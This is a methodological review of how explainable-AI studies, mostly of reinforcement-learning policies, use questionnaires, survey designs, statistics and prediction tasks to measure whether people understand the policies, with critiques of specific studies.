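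Hoffman and colleagues tested the satisfaction scale on eight volunteers, who rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The reported test statistic of 0.455 does not match the reported p-value, but 4.55 would match, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The average of 42.75 also exceeds the maximum of 40 for an eight-item scale with five points per item. The volunteers may have answered all nine draft items.

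The evidence for the newer scales is stronger. Wijekoon and colleagues showed 238 people either a good or a deliberately poor version of a course-advice chatbot or a welfare website. The good versions averaged 71 out of 90 and the poor ones 58. One person's answers were much less informative, though. A statistical model used the 18 answers to predict which version a person had seen and was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Schuff and colleagues varied how many examples of the shape-sorting program's behaviour people saw and how consistent the examples were. These differences accounted for about a quarter of the variation in perceived predictability among 200 people.

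In a more revealing test, Silva and colleagues paid 286 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to answer 14 multiple-choice questions about the likely preferences and actions of imaginary people. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. Seven groups each saw a different form of explanation, and an eighth group saw none. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the results do not depend on how well any algorithm produces them. Everyone then completed the 30 items. The maximum total is 210, and neutral answers throughout would give 120.

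| What the group saw | Average total |
|---|---|
| How the scenario would have to change for the second-likeliest answer | 177 |
| Three similar examples with their answers | 172 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| A relevance score for each feature | 167 |
| The percentage of experts choosing each answer | 166 |
| A decision tree with three true/false checks | 164 |
| No explanation | 158 |
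| A probability for each answer | 145 |

People who had seen no explanations still rated them 5.3 out of 7 on average, generally agreeing with statements such as "The explanations were useful". They were probably rating the agent or its suggestions, and the other groups may have done so to some extent too. Only the explanations of how the scenario would have to change scored significantly higher than no explanation; the decision tree, the form that the POETREE physicians liked best, did not. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a no-explanation group in every study as a baseline for people's performance. This result suggests that such a group is just as useful for checking the questionnaire.

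### Criterion validity

Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with an outside standard. For a questionnaire about understanding, the obvious standard is a task that requires understanding. Silva and colleagues correlated their questionnaire ratings with several other measures. A correlation is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rank people identically. The ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with trust in the agent, 0.43 with how kind, friendly and intelligent the agent seemed, and 0.15 with the number of questions people answered correctly. The last correlation means that the ratings account for about 2% of the differences in people's rankings on accuracy.

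Accuracy was also a poor test of understanding, because the participants answered questions about imaginary people. They never had to predict what the agent would suggest, and someone who ignored the agent could still answer every question correctly. The ratings had no detectable relation to how often people accepted the agent's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The form of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy either. Silva and colleagues nevertheless write that explainability "significantly improves performance", although they say elsewhere that they did not investigate cause and effect.

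Silva and colleagues regard the correlation with trust as support for their questionnaire, because the trust questionnaire has no items in common with it. But the same correlation would appear if people who liked the agent gave it high marks for everything. The 30 items include "I would be able to repeat the steps that the agent took", which comes close to forward simulation. Asking people to repeat the steps would have shown whether those who agreed could do it. Silva and colleagues describe the questionnaire as a proposal for others to verify. They also cut it to 14 items in three groups, which they call transparency, usability and simulatability, with alphas between 0.81 and 0.83. They leave validating this short version to future work.

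Schuff and colleagues showed people 20 decisions by a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new sentences. The correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was 0.05, though a more flexible model that accounted for other measures found a modest link. Schuff and colleagues conclude that feeling able to predict a system is distinct from being able to do so, and that researchers should measure both. On that view, the low correlation reflects a gap between people's perceived and actual ability rather than a flaw in the scale, but researchers still shouldn't use the scale as a substitute for the prediction task.

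### Borrowing a questionnaire for a policy

Questionnaires can lose some of their meaning when researchers adapt them to a new subject. The System Usability Scale alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, so a person who agrees with all ten gets a middling score. All ten statements in the System Causability Scale are favourable, so the same person would get 0.80 out of 1. Holzinger and colleagues illustrated the scale with one doctor's ratings of a heart-disease risk calculator, which totalled 43 out of 50, or 0.86. That score is hard to judge without scores for other tools. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as the average causability score, but Holzinger and colleagues give 68 out of 100 as the average for the usability scale, which has different items and scoring. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred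 Explainable AI* (2025) points out that both scales put brevity ahead of "absolute validity".

Questionnaire items about policies are also harder to word, because an agent keeps acting and may give many explanations. In Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, 38 people played a cooking game with a partner that followed a two-level policy. The upper level chose one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot, and the lower level chose the moves. One group read short messages about the current subtask, another heard them as speech and a third got none. A message could appear every six seconds over four 80-second sessions, so a player might receive about 50, and an item about "this explanation" would not have made clear which one it referred to.

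Fernandes and Sardinha used two questionnaires about robots. Godspeed covers impressions such as how humanlike, likeable and intelligent a robot seems. The other, by Guy Hoffman (not the Robert Hoffman who led the work on the satisfaction scale), covers how smoothly a person and a robot work together. Fernandes and Sardinha changed "robot" to "agent" throughout this teamwork questionnaire and offered it in English and Brazilian Portuguese. They also added "I had to take charge to ensure the human-agent team performed well", a sharper version of an existing item. The original had two items about whether the robot was trustworthy. Fernandes and Sardinha printed one of these and counted it toward both the trust subscale and the subscale for good qualities in a teammate.

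The reliability of the subscales varied widely, with an alpha of 0.76 for the bond with the agent, 0.59 for good teammate qualities, 0.41 for trust and −0.08 for perceived safety. A negative alpha means that high answers to some items tended to go with low answers to others, so adding them up made little sense. Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the negative alpha to one item, which asks people to place themselves between "quiescent" and "surprised". They attribute the low alpha for trust to the subscale having only two items. Short scales tend to have lower alphas, but an alpha of 0.41 from two items implies a correlation of only about 0.26 between them. By comparison, the two-item parts of Schuff and colleagues' scale had reliabilities of about 0.9 in one study and 0.7 in the other.

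It isn't clear that the rewording caused the low alphas. The lowest came from Godspeed, for which the paper lists no changes, and nobody in the study answered the original teamwork questionnaire for comparison. Fernandes and Sardinha treat the results from the weak subscales as inconclusive, which seems right. Their main finding comes from the more reliable bond subscale. People who heard the messages rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who received no messages.

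One player told Fernandes and Sardinha that the agent repeatedly announced one task and then carried out a different one. The policy chooses its subtask again at every time step, so a message can be true when it appears and out of date a moment later. On the System Causability Scale, this player would probably have disagreed with "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations", even though every message had correctly reported the current subtask. The low mark would have been for the policy's behaviour, which suggests a problem that better wording would not solve. To compare representations with such items, a researcher would have to keep the behaviour the same, for example by showing the cart-pole tree beside the weighted sum that makes the same choice in every state.

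### A single question or a scale

Asking a single question, such as "How interpretable is this policy?", avoids some of these difficulties but creates others. It is quick, which matters with busy doctors, and a reader can see exactly what the researcher asked. But a physician could base the answer on how easy the tree was to follow, how familiar it looked or how sensible the care was, and the researcher could not tell which from one number. Schuff and colleagues add a statistical objection. Researchers need more than one item to estimate, from the correlations between items, how closely each is tied to the underlying quality. They also cannot calculate alpha for a single item, because the formula divides by k − 1, which is zero. Schuff and colleagues accept that a single question can be valid, but they want evidence for it. A researcher could get some by asking the same physicians again a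 month later, or by comparing their scores with their performance on a task.

Gyevnar and Towers write that reinforcement learning researchers often apply Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without a grounding in survey design, which can bias the results. According to them, researchers then call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it works for its intended purpose and audience. Gyevnar and Towers also warn that ratings may depend on who the raters are and how each question is phrased. They don't name any studies that made these mistakes, so it is hard to know how common the mistakes are.

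Hoffman and colleagues claim that their two tests "show that the ES scale is valid", which is too strong a conclusion from a lenient count of expert opinion and a trial with eight volunteers. But they claim only that the scale is a valid measure of satisfaction. They hypothesize that satisfying explanations help users understand the system, and they propose separate methods for assessing how users think it works and how well they perform with it. The later version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), again lists satisfaction as one of six things to assess. A researcher who uses only the satisfaction scale omits the measures they recommend for testing whether users understood the policy.

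## How can the design of a study change the ratings?

A well-built questionnaire can still give misleading ratings if the question favours one form, the rival form is poor or people answer at the wrong moment. Few studies of policies have tested for these effects, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with phones, websites and programs that label photographs.

### Questions that contain the answer

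Each question in the INTERPOLE survey supplied a hypothesis, so the clinicians could answer by matching a sentence to a picture. The choice of hypothesis may therefore have affected which representation did best. The hypothesis that doctors order fewer scans for patients who appear normal matches the labels on the triangle almost word for word. If Hüyük and colleagues had instead used the hypothesis that a scan is worth more for an impaired patient than for one with dementia, the table of rewards would have had the advantage.

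People also tend to believe a claim that comes with an explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured this in 19 small studies with 950 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants judged image classifiers, programs that name what a photo shows. In one task, they saw a photo of a bird, the program's prediction and an explanation, such as a heatmap of the parts of the photo that mattered most, and said whether they thought the prediction was right. They believed about 60% of the wrong predictions. In the other task, they saw four predictions, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. This was the main task, partly because people have to compare the explanations instead of going along with a single one.

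A survey about policies could use the same design. One clinician would see the triangle with four statements about when doctors order scans, and would try to pick the only one that is true of the policy. Another would see the same four statements with the table of rewards. Neither the triangle nor the table would then benefit from a sentence written to match it, and the researcher could mark the answers right or wrong.

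### The choice of rival forms

Which form people prefer depends on the alternatives they are shown. Doctors preferred boundaries to rewards in one survey, and trees to boundaries in the next. The alternatives can also change the score people give a single form. In *Getting the right design and the design right*, Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006) compared tests of one interface with tests of three that did the same things in different styles. People who saw only one design rated it significantly higher, and criticised it less, than people who saw the same design among three. A score of 8.3 from physicians who have also seen a decision tree and a neural network is therefore not comparable to an 8.3 from physicians who have seen nothing else. Tohidi and colleagues recommend showing alternatives because they think this makes the ratings more accurate. A researcher could also ask each physician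 to rate one randomly chosen form before seeing the others, and again afterwards.

The alternatives also have to be good. The network in the POETREE survey was easy to beat because it was shown as rows of unexplained numbers. Sometimes no good alternative exists. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) wanted to summarise the behaviour of a team of robots that each have their own policy. Their method works out which robots do which tasks, and which tasks must come before others. They knew of no other method for such teams, so they compared theirs with an adapted single-agent method, which draws a separate graph for each robot.

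Boggess and colleagues compared their new summary of a robot team's plans with graphs. In a test with nine robots and seven tasks, the graphs had 534 nodes in total and the summary had eight. However, the graphs covered 100 runs and the summary covered one. All 100 runs produced different summaries, so showing them all would have taken about 800 nodes. For their study with 20 people, they made both forms easier to read by showing only the team's three most frequent plans in the summary and highlighting each robot's most likely sequence of tasks in the graphs. On average, people answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the summary and 3.1 with the graphs. Part of this gain may come from showing whole-team plans, which could also have been drawn as graphs.

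Another common mismatch is comparing a picture with a table. The INTERPOLE survey compared a drawing of the boundaries with a table of rewards, so some people may have voted for the drawing because they prefer drawings in general. A bar chart of the rewards would have been a fairer comparison. Boggess and colleagues did the opposite, showing their new summary as a table of robots and tasks with a list of ordering rules, and the rival method as graphs. Participants scored higher with the table but rated it higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have been used to the flowchart-like layout of the graphs, which is also what the POETREE physicians liked about trees.

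### Policies that differ in size or quality

Representations often differ in size as well as form. The appendix to *POETREE* gives the number of parameters in each of the four designs that contain a tree:

| Design | Parameters | Physicians' score out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 36 | 9.3 |
| POETREE | 122 | 8.3 |
| Two trees | 167 | 6.3 |
| Network and tree | 253 | 5.0 |

The more parameters a design had, the lower its score, although parameter counts are only a rough guide to what the physicians saw, because the printed trees leave many parameters out. The physicians may have disliked having a separate component between a patient's history and the decision, or they may have preferred smaller models. These four designs cannot separate the two explanations, and a researcher would need small and large versions of each to do so.

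The policies being compared can also differ in quality. In the INTERPOLE survey, the rewards and the boundaries came from two different methods. The method behind the rewards scored 0.54 at predicting scans, compared with INTERPOLE's 0.60, so the clinicians were comparing two accounts of what doctors do, one slightly more accurate than the other. With extra computation, Hüyük and colleagues could in principle have shown the clinicians one policy in two forms. Rewards, together with a model of how beliefs change, imply a best action for every belief, so the researchers could have worked out those actions and drawn the resulting boundary on the triangle.

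Raters who aren't told how well each policy performs may guess, and their guess can affect their preference. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a program without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. A survey of policies could ask the same question or, if both policies perform equally well, tell raters so.

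### Tutorials and order

Most doctors know flow charts and few have seen a belief triangle, so a study has to teach people how to read at least some of the forms, and the teaching can favour one of them. Kim and colleagues faced this problem when they tested ProtoTree, a decision tree that asks at each step whether a photo contains something similar to a stored image patch. The full tree has 511 questions, and people in a pilot study found it overwhelming, so the researchers showed the program's path through the tree and left only the last two questions to the participants. They also added a lesson on decision trees with two warm-up exercises.

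Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly. With ProtoTree, they picked the right prediction 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The first result showed that they understood decision trees, so the difficulty was probably in judging whether two patches of a photo match. But the extra teaching and the shortened tree make it harder to compare ProtoTree with the other methods, for which participants were prepared differently.

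In the INTERPOLE survey, the question about patient histories was on slide 5 of 9 and the question about policies was on slide 9. Clinicians who read the slides in order had therefore already answered a question about a belief triangle before they compared the triangle with the table of rewards. The presentation had explained rewards too, but no earlier question was about them. A practice question on each format would have made the comparison fairer. Boggess and colleagues similarly gave participants a short tutorial and check questions before each method.

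They also counterbalanced the order, so half the participants saw the new summary first and half saw the graphs first. This spreads the effects of practice and tiredness equally across both forms. Counterbalancing works less well if the effect of order is uneven. For example, if reading a tree first makes the triangle easier to understand, but reading the triangle first does not help with the tree, the triangle has an advantage even though the order is balanced. A researcher can check for this by comparing only the first form that each person saw. Counterbalancing also does not remove the effect that Tohidi and colleagues found, because everyone still sees more than one form.

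### Guessing which form is the researchers' own

Participants often try to work out what a study is meant to show, and many want to help. Psychologists call the cues they use demand characteristics. In *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) tested this by showing 200 men in Bangalore the same music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said one phone used "my new player". Of the 200 men, 103 preferred that phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The bias was largest when a foreign researcher with a translator interviewed rickshaw drivers (35 to 7) and smallest when a local researcher interviewed university students (24 to 14).

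Dell and colleagues then made one of the videos visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither video, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer said the worse video was hers, 27 of 50 preferred it.

A much weaker cue, such as a label, can also change ratings. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically, but one was labelled "new" and the other "old". Up to 77% of people preferred the "new" one, and ratings of the search engine rose by up to 7.1%. Performance changed less consistently, but people missed their target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse, so task-based measures are not completely safe from this bias.

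The usual protection is blinding, which means not telling the raters which method the researchers proposed. Both surveys of doctors did this. Blinding removes the most obvious cue, but a doctor who sees a familiar table beside an unusual triangle can probably still guess which one is new. The presentation in the *POETREE* survey began with the goal of representing decisions "in an intelligible way", so a network shown as rows of numbers was unlikely to be the proposed method.

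Researchers disagree about how much such guesses matter. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. That test used survey experiments, whereas the interviewer in Bangalore stood beside the person and said the phone was her own work. The doctors' surveys were probably somewhere between the two, because they included a presentation but no claim of ownership.

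Some remedies take almost no effort. In *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), a small study of a tool for writing prompts, participants filled in their questionnaires while the experimenter was out of the room. A sham comparison is a more thorough check. A researcher could show doctors the same tree twice, once in a plain style and once in the style of the new method, and count how many prefer the restyled copy. Such controls seem uncommon. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) searched a large library of computing papers and found four studies that compared a working system with a sham one.

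### Ratings before and after a test

Suppose a person reads the cart-pole tree, predicts ten of its pushes and then learns that six predictions were right. The researcher could ask the person to rate how well they understand the tree after the reading, after the predictions or after the score. The person would be answering the same question with different evidence each time.

Kim and colleagues asked at all three points, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good":

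| When people rated their understanding | Average |
|---|---|
| After the explanation of the method | 3.7 |
| After the task | 3.8 |
| After seeing their own score | 3.5 |

The fall at the end was statistically significant. Several participants wrote that they had done worse than they expected, and none wrote that they had done better.

The first rating mostly reflects how clear the lesson seemed. The second also reflects how the task felt, which can be misleading because someone who always applies the wrong rule may find the task easy. The third partly reflects the score. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something. In *HIVE*, doing the task did not weaken this illusion, and seeing the score weakened it only a little. Ratings dropped by 0.3, which is small compared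 with their standard deviation of about 1. People still rated themselves between fair and good, although their accuracy on several of the tasks was close to chance.

In the robot study, Boggess and colleagues told participants how accurate they had been before asking for any ratings. A participant who learns that they got five of six questions right with one form and three with the other has a reason to prefer the first, however clear either form looked. This order should have widened the gap in ratings in favour of the new summary, which had the better scores, so it is more surprising that only the ratings for completeness differed. The difference in scores, about one question in six, may have been too small for participants to care about.

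In a second study, 21 people used written explanations of the robots' behaviour. Their scores improved much more, and all seven ratings rose. Boggess and colleagues mention telling people their accuracy in the first study but not in the second, so it is unclear whether feedback contributed to the second study's higher ratings.

A rating given after participants see their scores cannot independently support those scores, because the scores have already influenced it. The two will probably also correlate more strongly than they would otherwise. A researcher who wants to know whether people can tell how well they understand a policy should ask before revealing the scores. If the aim is an informed opinion, such as from doctors choosing between two forms for their hospital, asking afterwards makes more sense, and a study can do both by adding one question.

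Repeated ratings are also hard to compare because people's standards change. In *Information That Matters* (2024), 24 people rated how well they understood an automated decision system before receiving any explanation of it. Only four said that they did not understand it well, and some of the others relied on general impressions, such as media coverage of AI. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants gave the same rating before and after seeing explanations, but said that they now understood more. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they expected more of a "good understanding". People can therefore learn something without their ratings changing. One remedy is to ask people afterwards to rate their earlier understanding again, so that both ratings use the same standard.

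### Seven of nine and five of five

Small surveys can also produce a clear-looking majority by chance. The binomial test calculates how likely this is. If the nine INTERPOLE clinicians had no preference between boundaries and rewards, each answer would be like a coin toss, and there would be 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sets of answers. Of these, 36 have seven votes for the boundary, nine have eight and one has nine. The probability of at least seven votes is therefore 46/512, or 0.09. An equally large majority for the rewards would have been just as notable, so the two-sided probability is twice that, about 0.18, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

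The 95% confidence interval, the range of true percentages that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 40% to 97%. The survey is therefore compatible with nearly all clinicians preferring boundaries or with a modest majority preferring rewards.

All five physicians in the POETREE study ranked the tree above the boundaries. If each physician were equally likely to prefer either one, the two-sided probability of a unanimous result would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the share of physicians who prefer the tree runs from 48% to 100%. With five people, no result could have gone below 0.05 on this test, whereas six unanimous physicians would have reached 0.03.

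A weak baseline can make a small survey look conclusive. Three forms can be ranked in six ways, so the probability that five random rankings all agree is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 1,296. But this calculation counts everyone ranking the network last as evidence of agreement, and that result was hardly in doubt. Without the network, there are only five choices between a tree and a map, and the probability that they all agree is again 0.06.

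Power is the probability that a study will detect a preference that really exists. Suppose that 70% of all doctors prefer trees to boundaries. The usual approximation for the number of raters needed to detect this with 80% power is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The exact binomial test needs about 49 raters. With nine raters, at least eight would have to agree for the result to pass the threshold, which happens only about 20% of the time if 70% of doctors actually prefer trees. A study needs about 20 raters if 80% of doctors prefer trees, but nearly 200 if only 60% do.

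Forty-seven raters cost little if they are members of the public. One of the *HIVE* studies paid 50 people a total of $70. Researchers who need doctors could get more information from each one by asking about several policies. But answers from the same doctor tend to be alike, so nine doctors who each judge five policies provide less information than 45 doctors who each judge one. Adding raters doesn't correct a biased question. Asking 90 clinicians the original INTERPOLE question would give a narrower interval, but the wording would bias answers towards the triangle just as much.

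### Ratings as numbers

Researchers disagree about whether it is valid to average the answers to a Likert item. The answers have an order, but the steps between them may not be equal. Suppose three physicians all rate a tree "good" (4), while two rate a map "fair" (3) and the third rates it "excellent" (5). The tree has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.7. But if the physicians consider "excellent" to be three steps above "good" rather than one, it should count as 7. The same answers then give the map the higher average, 4.3 against 4.0.

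Critics of averaging prefer tests that rely on the order of the answers. The simplest is the sign test, which counts how many people rated the tree above the map and applies the binomial test to the count. Boggess and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for their ratings and the t-test, which compares averages, for the number of correct answers. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size and checks whether the larger differences mostly have the same sign. It depends less on the exact numbers than an average does, but it still assumes that a difference of two steps is always larger than a difference of one.

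Defenders of averaging reply that uneven steps matter less when a researcher adds up several items, and that the two kinds of test usually lead to the same conclusion. Both points are reasonable for a long questionnaire with many raters, but weaker for one question put to five physicians. A third option, ordinal regression, allows for unequal steps. It assumes that each person has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale and estimates where the cut-offs between the answers lie, but it needs far more data than the surveys of doctors collected. With so few raters, the best solution is probably to print every answer, as Hüyük and colleagues did, so that readers don't have to rely on an average.

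### Preregistration

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes the hypotheses, the number of participants and the planned analysis before collecting any data. This makes it harder to choose the most favourable result afterwards. It doesn't prevent leading questions or weak baselines, because a researcher can preregister those too.

In the robot study, Boggess and colleagues predicted that their summary would get higher ratings, but did not say on how many of the seven qualities. Ratings of completeness differed, with a p-value of about 0.04, and they concluded that the data partially supported the prediction. But if there were no real differences and the seven tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.007 here. The difference in completeness would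 not pass, whereas most of the differences in the study of written explanations would. The correction is somewhat too strict, because people who like a summary tend to rate it highly on everything. A preregistered plan could have avoided the problem by naming one quality, such as understanding, as the main outcome.

Fixing the number of raters in advance matters just as much in a small survey. A researcher who checks the votes after each doctor and stops when the majority looks large enough will too often find a "significant" preference when doctors have none.

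## How is understanding of a policy tested by tasks?

Gyevnar and Towers list task-based measures that suit reinforcement learning, give the strengths and weaknesses of each, and illustrate them with an invented grid game in which a soldier protects villagers from skeletons. The short cart-pole tree is enough to illustrate most of these measures. It pushes right if the angle is above −0.02 and the angular velocity is above −0.30, and left otherwise.

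### Predicting the next action

In a forward simulation task, people predict the policy's action in several states, and their score is the share of correct predictions. For the cart-pole tree, the correct answer for an angle of 0.05 and an angular velocity of −0.4 is "left". The test is easy to prepare because the researcher needs only a set of states and the policy's action in each. If there are too many actions to list, people can choose from a shortlist. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking for the next several actions, or for the action the agent rates worst.

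Such a test has two drawbacks. The explanation cannot mention the next action, even if real users would want to know it, and people can often predict an action without reading the policy. For example, most people would push the cart toward the side the pole is leaning to, and in many states the tree does the same. The state above is a better test because the pole leans right but the tree pushes left.

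People also get some answers right by luck. The usual correction for guessing is:

corrected score = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here p is the proportion of correct answers and k is the number of options. The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options. If they know a fraction c of the answers, they also get 1/k of the rest right, so p = c + (1 − c)/k. Solving for c gives the formula.

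If a person predicts eight of ten cart-pole pushes correctly, with two possible pushes each time, their score corrected for guessing is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. We would expect the same score from someone who knew six answers and guessed the other four, getting two right. In a game with nine actions, 80% accuracy would give a corrected score of 0.78. In *HIVE*, participants using ProtoTree picked the correct one of four predictions 34% of the time, which gives a corrected score of 0.12.

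The correction fails when a policy strongly favours one action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained several agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions. One agent took action 8 in all of the roughly 170,000 recorded states. A person who always answered "8" would score 100%, and the correction would not lower that score. A better baseline is the score b of a person who always names the most common action, which corrects a score p to (p − b) / (1 − b). If the correct answer is "right" in 70% of the cart-pole questions, a person who gets 80% correct has a corrected score of only (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.33. The score of a group that sees no policy is a better baseline still, because it also includes whatever people can work out from common sense.

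### Changing the state to change the action

In a counterfactual task, people have to find a change in the state that would make the policy act differently. They can pick one from a list or edit the state on a screen, and the researcher checks the answer by running the policy on the new state. Gyevnar and Towers distinguish between asking for a change that leads to any other action and asking for one that leads to a particular action. The two questions are the same when the policy has only two actions, as in the cart-pole task.

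Answers are harder to mark when people have to find the smallest change that would alter the policy's action. At an angle of 0.05 and an angular velocity of −0.2, the tree pushes right. It would push left if the angle fell by 0.07 or the angular velocity fell by 0.10. Although 0.07 is the smaller number, it is in radians and 0.10 is in radians per second, so the researcher has to decide how to compare them before there is a correct answer. For a neural network, finding the smallest change can also take a lot of computing.

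The task favours trees because a reader can see each threshold and work out how far away it is. It is unsuitable for testing counterfactual explanations, such as "the cart would have gone left if the angle had been −0.02", because they contain the answer.

### Identifying a goal

To test whether people know an agent's goal, Gyevnar and Towers propose training several agents in the same environment with different reward functions. People then see one agent's behaviour with an explanation, and pick its goal from a list of descriptions. In the grid game, the options include protecting the villager, only killing skeletons and dying as soon as possible. Including strange goals helps identify people who assume that the agent has the same goal as a sensible player.

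The answers are easy to mark, but the test takes a lot of work to prepare because every goal needs its own reward function and trained agent. The reward function is also an imperfect answer key, because an agent may fail to learn the intended goal, and agents trained on different goals may behave almost identically. This could happen with one agent trained to keep the pole upright and another trained to keep it upright near the centre of the track. The researcher should therefore check that the agents behave differently in the examples people see.

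Sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, are more useful for understanding the next few dozen actions. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the states by hand. The score then measures agreement with the labeller. Some policies don't have this problem. For example, the cooking agent that Fernandes and Sardinha studied chose explicitly from twelve subtasks, so its program always contained the correct answer.

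### Matching videos and finding faults

Another task is to read a policy and pick which of several videos shows an agent following it. The researcher can correct the score for guessing as before, with k as the number of videos. Unlike next-action prediction, this task tests whether people can foresee where many small decisions lead. But people also need to know how the cart and pole move, so a wrong answer could come from misunderstanding the physics rather than the policy. If only one video shows the pole falling, people may pick or reject it just for that. And if two policies choose the same actions throughout a clip, there is no single right answer.

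A fault-finding task is closer to the reason hospitals or engineers would want a readable policy. The researcher could reverse one action in a tree, or move a threshold, and ask people to find the mistake. The score has to include false alarms as well as faults found, because a person who marks every line as faulty will find every fault.

Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real fault in a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Fewer of these patients died because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Anyone who could read the model could have stated its asthma rule correctly, but recognising the rule as dangerous required some medical knowledge. Lage and colleagues consider error-finding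 harder to study under controlled conditions than simpler tasks.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well a person and an agent perform as a team, or how often they get in each other's way. These measures matter in practice but are indirect evidence of understanding, since a skilled player might do well while ignoring the explanation.

### Time taken

Researchers can easily time any of these tasks. A long time suggests that a policy is hard to follow, but it can also mean that the person was being careful or was interrupted. A short time can mean that the person guessed. Gyevnar and Towers call the measure "very noisy" and recommend using it with another measure, for example by comparing the times for correct and incorrect answers. Time is especially hard to interpret if the researcher does not report how many answers were right.

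### Fifteen people and three cart-pole policies

In 2020, Silva and colleagues ran one of the few studies in which people traced different representations of a policy by hand. In an online questionnaire, fifteen people each received a decision tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network for the cart-pole task, and used each one to predict the agent's action in five states. After making the predictions for each policy, they rated their agreement with statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" and "The model is difficult to understand" on a scale from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree). The researchers also timed them.

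The ratings differed strongly between the forms (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001). This F value implies that the form accounted for about 58% of the variation in ratings that remained after removing each person's general tendency to rate high or low. The times also differed between the forms (Friedman's Q = 26, p < 0.0001). With 15 people and three forms, Q would reach its maximum of 30 if everyone's times fell in the same order, so the order was nearly the same across participants.

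| Form | Average cart-pole score (maximum 500) | Rating compared with the network | Time compared with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 499.5 | Higher (t = 6.02) | Shorter (z = −4.07) |
| Rule list | 414.4 | Higher (t = 4.24) | Shorter (z = −5.23) |
| Simplified network | Not reported | – | – |

The test statistics also suggest that the tree had the larger advantage in ratings and the list the larger advantage in speed. Silva and colleagues report no direct test between the tree and the list, so this difference could be due to chance. Still, which form does better could depend on the measure.

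Participants performed a forward simulation, making 75 predictions with each form, but the study does not report the most important result, how many predictions were correct, in the main text or the appendices printed with it. It used ratings to test the hypothesis that trees and lists are more interpretable than a network, and times to test the hypothesis that they are more efficient. A person who misread the tree quickly and then called it easy to follow would have supported both hypotheses. Accuracy would also have needed careful handling, because with two possible actions, a person who guesses on five states has a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

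### What simplifying the network changed

Silva and colleagues showed participants an altered version of the network that had learned to balance the pole. They reduced its weights to two possible values to make the arithmetic easier and less frustrating. The version shown also had no nonlinear steps between layers, so it was equivalent to one weighted sum of the measurements for each action, regardless of its depth. The study therefore compared a tree and a rule list with a weighted sum, and it provides little evidence about networks with hundreds of nonlinear units.

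The simplification makes the result more convincing in one respect, because the tree and the list did better than a network that the researchers had made easier to use. When participants saw the full network after the questionnaire, they consistently said that they would have given up if asked to use it.

But changing the weights can also change the policy. The leaderboard rule pushes the cart right if 3 × angle + angular velocity is above zero. At an angle of 0.05 and an angular velocity of −0.1, the sum is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the cart goes right. If both weights become 1, the sum is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 and the cart goes left. Silva and colleagues do not report how well the simplified network balanced the pole. Participants could have agreed with the item "The decision-making process does not make sense" because the arithmetic was confusing or because the decisions were bad.

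### Where the claim about trees comes from

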